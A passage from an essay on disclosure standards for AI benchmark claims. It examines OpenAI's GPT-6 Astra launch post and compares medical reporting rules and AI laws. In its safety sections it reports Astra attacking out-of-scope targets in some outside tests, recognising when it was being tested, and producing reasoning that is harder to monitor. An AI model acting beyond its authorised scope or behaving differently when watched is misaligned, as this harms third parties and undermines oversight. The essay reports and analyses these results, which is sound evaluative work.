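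All fifteen answers go in a one-page table beside the result, so readers don't have to follow a link. A technical appendix holds the plan, the prompts, the result for each task, and the logs. Separating the table from the appendix suits the way people read such documents. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff and found that different readers needed different items. Their software has separate views for researchers and policy readers.

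The headline needs its own rules because many people, including some reporters, read no further. Campbell (2026) put the company's opening claim in the title of *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* and attributed it to OpenAI. NDTV led with the same claim and gave no benchmark score for any model. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted the phrase "the world's best computer use model" from launch materials that OpenAI had supplied in advance. TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* described the ARC-AGI-3 result as "third-party verification" but didn't mention the harness, and TNW later acknowledged the omission.

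By contrast, Fortune (2026) gave both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores and explained the harness in the same sentence, though its figure for the standard harness was 66% instead of 62.7%. These few articles aren't a representative sample, but they are consistent with the medical finding that spin in an abstract usually reaches the press release and the news. Fortune's version also shows that a journalist can fit the caveat into one sentence.

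### Matching claims to evidence

In *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, Creadore (2026) recommends that papers about agents include a matrix of claims and evidence. His own matrix covers Praxa, software that controls what an agent is allowed to do. Each row is a part of the system at a fixed version, and evidence in one row doesn't count for another. Each column is a kind of evidence, from checks of the code to results in real use.

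The matrix helps prevent a common confusion between passing unit tests and completing tasks. Praxa passed all 1,027 of its unit tests, which check that pieces of the code behave as the programmer intended. In a trial on real tasks, an agent with Praxa's reliability features succeeded in 17 of 36 attempts. A launch post that put "1,027 out of 1,027" next to a task score would make the product look far more capable than it is. The column for real use is empty, so Creadore makes no claim about real use.

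The matrix has no place to record a weak baseline or who did the checking, and Creadore ran most of the tests on his own product. It also sorts evidence by software component, while readers of an announcement start from its sentences. A table with one row per claim would be more useful for announcements.

### Marking the announcement

The marks below cover four claims in OpenAI's post as it stood about two days after the launch. The first is its opening description of Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The second is the ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9%, and the third is the fall from 48% to 0% in attacks on unauthorised targets. The fourth is praise from the head of Higgsfield AI, a customer, for Astra "using up to 20% fewer tokens than other models we've tested".

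"Met" means the main text or tables answer the item, and "footnote" means the numbered footnotes or the small print under the tables do. Partial answers count in OpenAI's favour, so "absent" means the post says almost nothing about the item. A dash means the item doesn't apply.

| Item | Most intelligent and aligned | ARC-AGI-3 | Safety comparison | Customer quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
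| 2. Choice of score | Footnote | Footnote | Footnote | Absent |
| 3. System and harness | Footnote | Footnote | Footnote | Absent |
| 4. Cost and limits | Met | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 5. Baseline | Met | Met | Met | Absent |
| 6. Differences in treatment | Footnote | Absent | Met | Absent |
| 7. Metric | Absent | Met | Met | Met |
| 8. What the metric leaves out | Footnote | Absent | Absent | Absent |
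| 9. Check on the score | Met | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 10. Runs and uncertainty | Footnote | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 11. Who did what | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 12. Choice of outsiders | – | Absent | – | Absent |
| 13. Where it applies | Absent | Absent | Met | Met |
| 14. Harms and contrary results | Met | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 15. Records and changes | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

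Another assessor could reasonably change several of these marks. Adding them up would be a mistake, because the opening claim has the most answers but is the least well supported of the four. It has the most answers because every table and footnote in the post can be used to assess it.

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing some unflattering details. In the main text, it admits that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a footnote, it warns that the benchmark's 300-turn limit distorted one of Sol's scores, a disclosure that makes Astra's lead look smaller. In another, it explains that it left two Claude models out of three science tests because they refused most of the questions.

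OpenAI could easily have met item 15, since it already keeps a dated log of changes at the top of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). After the changes of the first two days, Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score returned to its original 87.8%, again without an explanation in the post.

### "The world's most intelligent and aligned model"

OpenAI doesn't define "intelligent", but its tables allow a rough check. They include 26 rows that compare Astra's abilities with those of at least one Anthropic or Google model. Astra scores highest in 20 of these rows, ties in one and trails in five.

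| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| FrontierCode Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| FrontierCode Main | 53.3% | 53.5% |

This is a strong record, though OpenAI chose the rows and some of the leads are tiny. But Astra ranks fourth of the six models on the Intelligence Index, behind three of Anthropic's. The index combines many tests, which makes it the closest thing in the tables to a general measure of intelligence. A developer may argue that the index weights the wrong abilities, but would then have to name the measure it prefers.

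The evidence for "aligned" is thinner. Only one of the six rows under that heading includes another company's model, and none includes Google's. In the first sentence, OpenAI could have used the more careful wording that appears further down, such as "our most aligned model" and fewer misaligned outcomes than "any other frontier models tested".

The phrase "the world's" also goes out of date quickly. Less than six weeks after the launch, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize.

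### The ARC-AGI-3 score

The announcement omits that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% came from different harnesses. A fuller disclosure takes little space. The first line of ARC Prize's summary gives Astra's score and cost in each harness. Further down, ARC Prize lists the results at all six effort levels and states that it is not claiming Astra is an artificial general intelligence. It gives no interval for the scores, so even this report wouldn't meet every item in the proposed standard.

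Item 2 also matters here. Forlini reports that OpenAI's draft for journalists gave the score as 98.6%. That matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while 99.9% is the best of the six levels. The figure probably changed because the score was chosen differently, not because of a new test, and readers could have learned this from one line in a change log.

### The safety comparison

The system card describes this test much better than the announcement does. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the hacking benchmark ExploitGym and planted a second target in the surrounding systems. That target was easier to attack but outside the assignment. A well-behaved model should leave the second target alone, even if its attempts on the assigned target keep failing.

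OpenAI says it built no training environments to imitate this test, although Astra's training did penalise cheating on other tasks. That makes the 0% more impressive than it would be if Astra had practised on similar traps. OpenAI also warns that the test covers only two planted services and that a rate of zero doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary. It expanded on such limits in the system card six days after the launch, when most news stories had already appeared.

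The number of runs is still missing, but a reader can estimate it. OpenAI says Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on this test. That implies at least 400 runs, because a single case in fewer runs would round to a higher percentage. If those are the same runs, zero attacks in 400 would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.75%. The true limit is probably higher, because repeated runs on the same few tasks aren't independent. OpenAI already has the number of runs, so readers shouldn't have to estimate it.

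The figure for Sol is also uncertain, because the announcement gives 48% while the system card gives 55.4% at maximum effort. The announcement's small print describes scores as "the maximum at any effort", which is ambiguous when a lower score is better. Creadore advises reconciling the two figures in such cases or withholding both. One line naming the effort level would probably be enough here.

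An outside evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute, got a less favourable result. It put Astra in simulated hacking tests where the internet seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions beyond the intended scope, such as trying to get harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that affected its behaviour. The two tests differ, so this result doesn't contradict the 0%, but a reader who saw only the 0% would have too favourable a view of Astra's behaviour.

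OpenAI had a less dramatic result that might have made a better headline. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model, using another model to simulate the tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. These tasks cover a much wider range of work than the planted targets, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra showed signs of recognising a test more often than Sol (9.6% against 2.8%), but the gap in serious flags was about the same on tasks where neither model showed such signs.

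### The customer quotation

"Up to 20%" describes the largest saving. If Higgsfield tried ten kinds of work and Astra saved 20% of the tokens on one and none on the other nine, the quotation would be accurate and the average saving would be 2%.

The quotation also doesn't name the other models. According to TNW, Astra's price per token is two and a half times Sol's. If Sol was the comparison, a customer who used 20% fewer tokens would still pay twice as much (0.8 × 2.5 = 2).

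Item 12 covers how OpenAI chose the people it quotes. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that enthusiasts got an early look at the model and sceptics did not. He is a long-standing critic of the industry, though he calls Astra impressive. Higgsfield may well have had an excellent experience, but readers can't tell how many other companies tried the model or what they thought of it.

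### The four claims rewritten

Each rewritten claim is as strong as the published evidence allows.

| Original claim | Main evidence | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| The world's most intelligent and aligned model | OpenAI's tables | At its best effort setting, GPT-6 Astra beat every Claude and Gemini model we compared it with on 20 of 26 capability scores in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 leads on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 65.7 to 61.2. In our test of risky computer use, Astra misbehaved less often than the four other models we tested |
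| Saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score | ARC Prize's tests in two harnesses | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 99.9% |
| 48% for Sol, 0% for Astra | OpenAI's test with planted targets | On very hard hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked an unauthorised target in 48% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, both without production safeguards. In a different test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs |
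| Up to 20% fewer tokens than other models | Higgsfield's own tests, without published details | In Higgsfield AI's own tests, Astra's largest token saving over another model was about 20% |

Most of the rewritten claims are still good advertisements. The opening claim loses the most appeal, because no evidence in the post could support it as written. OpenAI shouldn't alter the customer's quotation, so it would print the rewritten version beside it or ask Higgsfield for the missing details.

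### A short version for a small company

A company with one product and a handful of staff needs a shorter disclosure list than OpenAI, which has teams to fill in forms. Eight lines would cover the main risks. Creadore is an independent researcher, so his 36 attempts with and without Praxa's reliability features are a good test of whether a small developer could complete the list.

| Line | Answer from Creadore's trial |
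|---|---|
| Headline | Turning on Praxa's reliability features made no difference to the number of tasks passed: 17 of 36 attempts with them and 17 of 36 without |
| Harness | One agent using GPT-4.1 mini, with up to 40 steps and seven minutes per attempt |
| Baseline | The same agent with the features off; it always ran first, and its software setup differed slightly |
| Metric | The benchmark's own tests passed; three attempts at each task |
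| Runs | 12 hand-picked tasks; 3 attempts on each side had no score, and we counted them as failures |
| Cost | 37% more input tokens and 51% more output tokens with the features on |
| Who checked | Nobody outside the project |
| Limits | One model and an old version of the benchmark; no evidence from real use |

Both sets of attempts finished within 43 minutes. Creadore already had every answer in his records, so filling in the eight lines would probably take him less than an hour. A later comparison used 192 calls to AI models and cost him about $2.68.

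The short form also shows how little the trial can settle. The pass counts differed on only three of the 12 tasks, and a rough calculation from those results gives a 95% interval of about 16 points either way. The features could therefore help or hinder substantially. Creadore draws no conclusion beyond the observed tie, and listing the facts briefly makes it easier to avoid overclaiming.

Anyone filling in the metric line would also have caught a small mistake. An earlier summary of the trial gave the share of tasks solved at least once but not the number of attempts. Creadore corrected it after checking the raw records.

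### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A company could disclose most of the fifteen items without giving competitors anything they could use. A competitor can't learn how to build a model from the number of runs, the effort level or the choice of baseline. In the ARC-AGI-3 case there was no secret to protect, because ARC Prize published both scores on launch day and, as TNW notes, any developer can use the features behind the higher score.

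The appendix is harder to publish because prompts and transcripts can contain valuable methods or customers' data. Creadore keeps his transcripts private but publishes totals and a digest of the raw results. If he later shows an auditor the raw results, the auditor can use the digest to confirm that nobody has altered them. A digest can't show that the original results were right, so a company that relies on one should let at least one outsider see the records.

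Dangerous details deserve more caution. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", meaning the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and the public would not benefit from an appendix of working attacks. OpenAI described a test built on 20 recent browser flaws without explaining how to exploit any of them, which is enough detail for most readers.

A detailed account of a safety test can also spoil the test, because later models may be trained on the account and recognise the test. Developers could publish the counts immediately and the full design once they have retired the test. Outsiders could not judge the design until then, so an independent evaluator would need to see it earlier.

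### Cost and speed

ARC Prize's twelve published runs of Astra cost about $358,000 in total, and repeating each one twice would cost another $717,000. The standard doesn't require repeat runs. "One run at each setting, so we can't give an interval" is an adequate answer to item 10, although it supports a weaker claim.

Filling in forms also takes time. Reuel and colleagues argue that manual checklists duplicate work and that developers have seldom adopted them. Their own cards accept partial answers and draw on existing records. The same approach would work here, because software can fill in the settings, the number of runs and the token counts. People would still have to read transcripts. If the refund vendor's staff spent five minutes on each of 60 transcripts, the work would take five hours, which seems reasonable for a product that handles other people's money.

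Fast releases make it hard to finish the full disclosure by launch day. Forlini reports that separate teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and pass them to a central team for publication. The layers help because only the headline has to be right on the first day, while the table could follow within days and the appendix within weeks. OpenAI's system card had six dated changes in its first month, including a corrected health score, so later additions are practical. A developer with no time to check which harness produced a number should leave that number out of the headline.

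### Box-ticking

A complete form can make a poor test look rigorous. A vendor could answer all fifteen items about a test against a chatbot that nobody uses any more, then advertise the result as "fully disclosed". This could easily happen, since OpenAI's announcement gives some kind of answer to ten of the fourteen items that apply to its opening claim.

For this reason, the standard has no total score and no badge. The developer writes out its answers instead of ticking boxes, so a buyer sees "three weeks of tuning for the agent, none for the chatbot" and can judge how much that matters. Some buyers won't read the table and will assume from a full page of answers that somebody competent has approved them, which is another reason to put the harness, baseline and metric in the headline.

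## Getting developers to follow a reporting standard

Medical journals have asked authors to follow reporting checklists since the 1990s, so there is evidence on how well this works. Asking for a checklist seems to do little by itself. Having an expert compare the paper with the checklist looks more promising, but it takes far more work.

### Asking for a checklist and checking it

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. For example, their papers were 81% more likely to explain how researchers kept recruiters from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. They described the treatments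 no more fully than papers in other journals did.

None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, and journals with careful editors may be more likely to endorse CONSORT. Endorsement could also mean as little as a recommendation in the instructions to authors. Turner and colleagues couldn't find out which journals checked that authors complied.

Later studies tested specific steps that journals took. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomly divided 1,689 animal research manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups. For one group, the journal asked authors to fill in the checklist for ARRIVE, the reporting guideline for animal studies, and give the page where each item appeared. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares papers from before and after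 the Nature journals began requiring a similar checklist at the revision stage.

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two trials in which journals emailed peer reviewers a list of ten important items to check. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a CONSORT expert checked each manuscript for eight items and told its authors exactly what was missing.

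| Step tested | Papers | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors fill in a checklist at submission | 672 | No paper met every requirement | No paper met every requirement; 1 of 38 items clearly improved |
| Authors fill in a checklist at revision | 384 | 0 of 203 reported all four key items | 31 of 181 did |
| Reviewers of trial reports get a reminder | 243 | 66.6% of ten items reported | 69.3% |
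| Reviewers of trial plans get a reminder | 178 | 45.6% of ten items reported | 46.1% |
| An expert sends authors specific requests | 24 | 5.7 of eight items reported | 7.0 |

At *PLOS ONE*, nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Only one item improved, with the share of papers describing how the animals were kept rising from 52% to 74%. Hair and colleagues designed the trial to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, so it could have missed smaller ones.

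Reporting improved in the Nature journals, while similar papers in other journals hardly changed over the same period. But the comparison wasn't randomised, and 83% of the later Nature papers still lacked at least one of the four items. Authors may also take a checklist more seriously when a prestigious journal has already asked them for a revision.

Among the randomised trials, the expert's requests had the clearest effect. They added 1.4 items out of eight (95% interval 0.3 to 2.6), after adjustment for the quality of the original manuscripts. However, the trial involved one expert at one journal, and the researchers estimated the final scores of six manuscripts that the journal rejected.

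The expert averaged 87 minutes per manuscript. At that rate, checking 1,000 papers about AI agents would take 1,450 hours, or about 36 working weeks for one person. Software could quickly flag a missing step limit, but a person would still have to judge whether the baseline was weak.

### What happened when reporting became law

In 2007, the US Congress required the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on a public registry, normally within a year of completion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors who don't. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting* gives the maximum fine as $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million a year.

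Many clinical trial sponsors have missed the legal deadline for reporting results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 64% of the trials, including 41% that were reported on time. Compliance had not improved for more than a year, and the researchers blamed weak enforcement.

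The law seems to have worked much better on companies that needed something from the FDA. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials that supported the approval of neuropsychiatric drugs. Companies had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements, and for all 41 of the later ones. Before the law, 17 of 29 trials without a positive result went unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, 1 in 6 were. The sample is small and other things changed over the period, but companies waiting for approval have an obvious reason to obey the regulator.

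Nobody knows what effect large fines would have, because the FDA has never imposed one under this law. The table of violations in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* lists eight companies and researchers and no penalties. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, a May 2026 post by TranspariMED, also reports eight formal notices and no fines. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial results to be public, partly blames the law's wording, because officials have to study each trial's files to find out whether the law covers it.

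The FDA's letters about missing trial results appear to be effective. The agency sends a warning before it issues a formal notice. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, obtained 57 of these warnings. More than 90% of the recipients had since posted their results, typically about three weeks after the warning. All three sponsors that had received formal notices by then complied within a month. The first, Acceleron Pharma, took less than 24 hours, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance*. Some recipients might have reported anyway, but the speed suggests that the letters made a difference.

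FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counts only 232 FDA warnings between 2013 and April 2026, when thousands of trials had overdue results. Campaigners had petitioned the agency to send at least 250 a year and to fine sponsors who still refused to report (FDA, 2024). According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its warnings but refused to commit to fines.

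On March 30, 2026, FDA tried an easier method and emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. It estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results, while an independent tracker put the share of missing results at 21.5%, so it is hard to agree on who has broken the rule even with a public registry.

A British parliamentary committee got universities to post more drug trial results without threatening to fine them. In January 2019, it wrote to universities about drug trials missing from the European registry and said it would hold a public hearing on their progress. *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average share of due results posted by 20 universities rose from 29% to 91% between 2018 and 2021.

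That average exaggerates the change, because a university with one overdue trial counts as much as one with sixty. Adding up the trials in Keestra and colleagues' table gives a rise from 51% to 93%, which is still large. The universities did little about trials the letters hadn't mentioned. In October 2020, only 10.2% of their trials on the US registry had results there.

### Conferences and journals

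AI conferences have some power over researchers because they can refuse to publish their papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, already requires authors to submit a checklist with each paper. Ding and colleagues have written a checklist for reviewers of papers about research agents. It links each disclosure to the failure it guards against and sets the minimum acceptable evidence.

Trials in medicine suggest that emailing reviewers a reporting checklist won't improve reporting much. A conference would probably do better to pay a few people to check the papers it has provisionally accepted, and to hold back publication until the authors supply what is missing. This would cost less than checking every submission, and authors would have a strong reason to reply.

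But conferences and journals don't control launch posts, where most buyers and journalists first see a claim. A company can announce an agent without submitting a paper.

### Benchmark operators

Benchmark operators have more influence over launch posts when developers want the operators' scores. ARC Prize, for example, controls access to its semi-private tasks and has promised to list labeled results from both of its harnesses.

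However, a company can leave out the label when it quotes the score in an announcement. ARC Prize could test models only for companies that agree to name the harness wherever they quote the score. It could also refuse to list a result when a developer won't disclose its settings.

An operator that imposes such a condition might lose early access to the next model, and a company that dislikes the condition can advertise its results on a different benchmark. Operators of benchmarks that anyone can download, such as SWE-bench, have even less leverage. They can keep a result off their own leaderboard, but they can't stop a developer from running the test and publishing the score.

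### Buyers

A buyer can ask for evidence that the public never sees. Before signing, the shop could require the refund vendor to complete the fifteen-item table and let the shop run the agent on its own past requests. The contract could also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model or the harness, since either change could make the old score meaningless.

Suppose a shop's contract with an agent vendor lets it cancel if the agent gets fewer than 60 of 100 requests right, with one attempt at each. An agent with a true success rate of 65% would fail this test by chance about one time in eight. The vendor will probably ask for a larger test or a lower threshold, and both sides will have to think about uncertainty before they sign.

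Negotiating with vendors for disclosure works best for large customers, such as governments and banks. A small business can't negotiate with a leading AI company, and what a large buyer learns usually stays confidential. Buyers could help each other by asking for the same short disclosure and allowing vendors to publish it.

### Public monitoring

Anyone can publish a list of missing disclosures. The database behind Evaluation Cards already shows which fields are empty for thousands of results, although some of the gaps come from the database rather than the developer. A more useful tracker would name the developer, link to the announcement and list what is missing. Its publisher would give the developer a week to reply before publication.

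Trackers for clinical trials have a mixed record. The UK parliamentary campaign had a public tracker showing which universities were behind on reporting, but a committee could also summon those universities to a hearing. DeVito and colleagues set up a similar tracker for the US law, and compliance stayed flat during the study period. A public tracker probably works better when someone with authority uses it.

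An AI tracker would also miss any test that a company did not disclose. Clinical trial trackers can count missing results because sponsors have to register trials in advance, but agent developers don't have to register their tests.

### Laws on AI claims

Recent AI laws mostly concern severe risks, while older laws on advertising and securities cover ordinary performance claims. The table describes the AI laws as they were enacted. Developers should check for later changes, because several of these laws have been politically disputed.

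| Rule | Claims it covers | What the developer must do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Report to the EU's AI Office how it tested each model for those risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from the most advanced models | Publish a report with each new model and avoid materially misleading statements about these risks | $1 million per violation |
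| New York's RAISE Act | Similar risks | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US consumer protection law | Most claims made to customers | Have evidence before making the claim | Varies; many cases end in an order without a fine |
| US securities law | Claims that matter to investors | Avoid false statements and half-truths | Varies |

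The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a reporting standard for AI tests. Companies that sign it agree to describe how they ran and scored each relevant test, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the results compare with any applicable human baselines. They must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Random selection prevents companies from picking the samples themselves, as the vendor did with the conversations in the refund example.

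Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the AI Act in some other way. The code's main weakness for buyers is that the full report goes to the regulator, while the public gets at most a summary. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start fining model developers in August 2026. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI.

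SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The law could therefore apply to a report that hides a dangerous test result, but not to an inflated coding score. A claim like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", made when the company's private estimate was just below two, would be a hard case. The statement was accurate and METR agreed that the overall risk was low, so a court might well accept it.

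New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Also in December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless Congress overrides them, a court blocks them or the states change them.

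### Advertising and securities cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading or unsupported advertising without an AI-specific law. For example, it brought a case against Workado, which sells a tool for detecting AI-written text, over a claim that treated the result of one test as if it applied to every use.

According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado advertised that its AI-text detector was over 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. The agency alleged that the detector's model had been built to classify academic writing, while customers mostly used it on marketing text. In tests on nonacademic AI-written text, it was right about 53% of the time.

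If every text in the test was AI-written, the 53% figure shows only how often the tool caught AI text, not how often it mislabelled human writing. A tool that labelled everything as AI-written would score 100% on such a test. The FTC announcement describes the figure as accuracy on "general-purpose content", so the mix of human and AI text is unclear. Either way, 53% is far below what Workado advertised.

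Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0. The order bars the company from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence. The proposed order also required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. That requirement would suit any agent vendor, but the order applies only to Workado.

The FTC has also acted on a claim comparing an AI product with people. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Such cases come one at a time, often long after customers have seen the advertisement, and they depend on the agency's priorities. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the administration's AI policy,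 though that case concerned fake reviews rather than accuracy.

Securities law protects investors, so it matters most for companies listed on a stock exchange. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled a case against Presto Automation without imposing a fine. Presto, formerly listed on Nasdaq, sold a voice agent for drive-through restaurants. It had said the agent eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders still needed human help.

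Suppose the refund vendor were publicly traded and told investors that its agent "solves 80% of requests", without mentioning that the agent had three tries at each. Investors could argue that this was a half-truth, but in a typical private fraud suit they would also have to show that the omission mattered to the share price or to their decisions, and that the company meant to mislead them or was reckless. If an engineer reported the best of three tries because her team always had, that might not count as intent or recklessness. Courts also tend to treat vague boasts such as "the world's most intelligent model" as sales talk.

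### Binding rules or voluntary norms

The best argument for binding rules is that a company can lose sales by reporting candidly. If the refund vendor reports 65% for single attempts while its rivals report their best of three, its agent will look worse even if it is better. A rule that applies to every vendor can fix this problem, which one vendor can't fix alone. Voluntary endorsement has also achieved little in some fields. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* reports that five years after the ARRIVE guideline was published, papers in journals that endorsed it were no more complete than papers elsewhere.

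Supporters of voluntary norms can reply that AI tests change faster than laws. A list of required settings written in 2023 would probably have left out effort levels and included temperature, which some recent models don't let users set. The FDA's experience also shows that officials can spend much of their time working out whom a law covers.

A stronger argument against penalties is that they could lead honest companies to disclose less. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled that staying silent does not by itself violate the main rule against securities fraud, whereas a half-truth can. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a developer to publish less. OpenAI volunteered in a footnote that a turn limit had distorted one of an older model's scores, and readers would lose such information if fear of lawsuits led companies to leave it out.

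A law requiring only a few disclosures would avoid much of this problem. Developers who publish a comparison would have to name the harness, baseline and metric, and keep the records that support it. A standards body could maintain a longer list of items to report and update it every year. Companies could respond by publishing fewer comparisons, but most want to advertise their scores.

The regulator should have enough staff to write to every developer that leaves something out, since letters have worked better than unenforced fines. It is less clear whether letters would work without a law behind them, because the sponsors and universities that responded all already had a duty to report. A campaign group could test this fairly cheaply by collecting 60 launch posts that don't name the harness or the baseline, writing to a randomly chosen half of the developers, and counting the corrections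 in both halves a month later.
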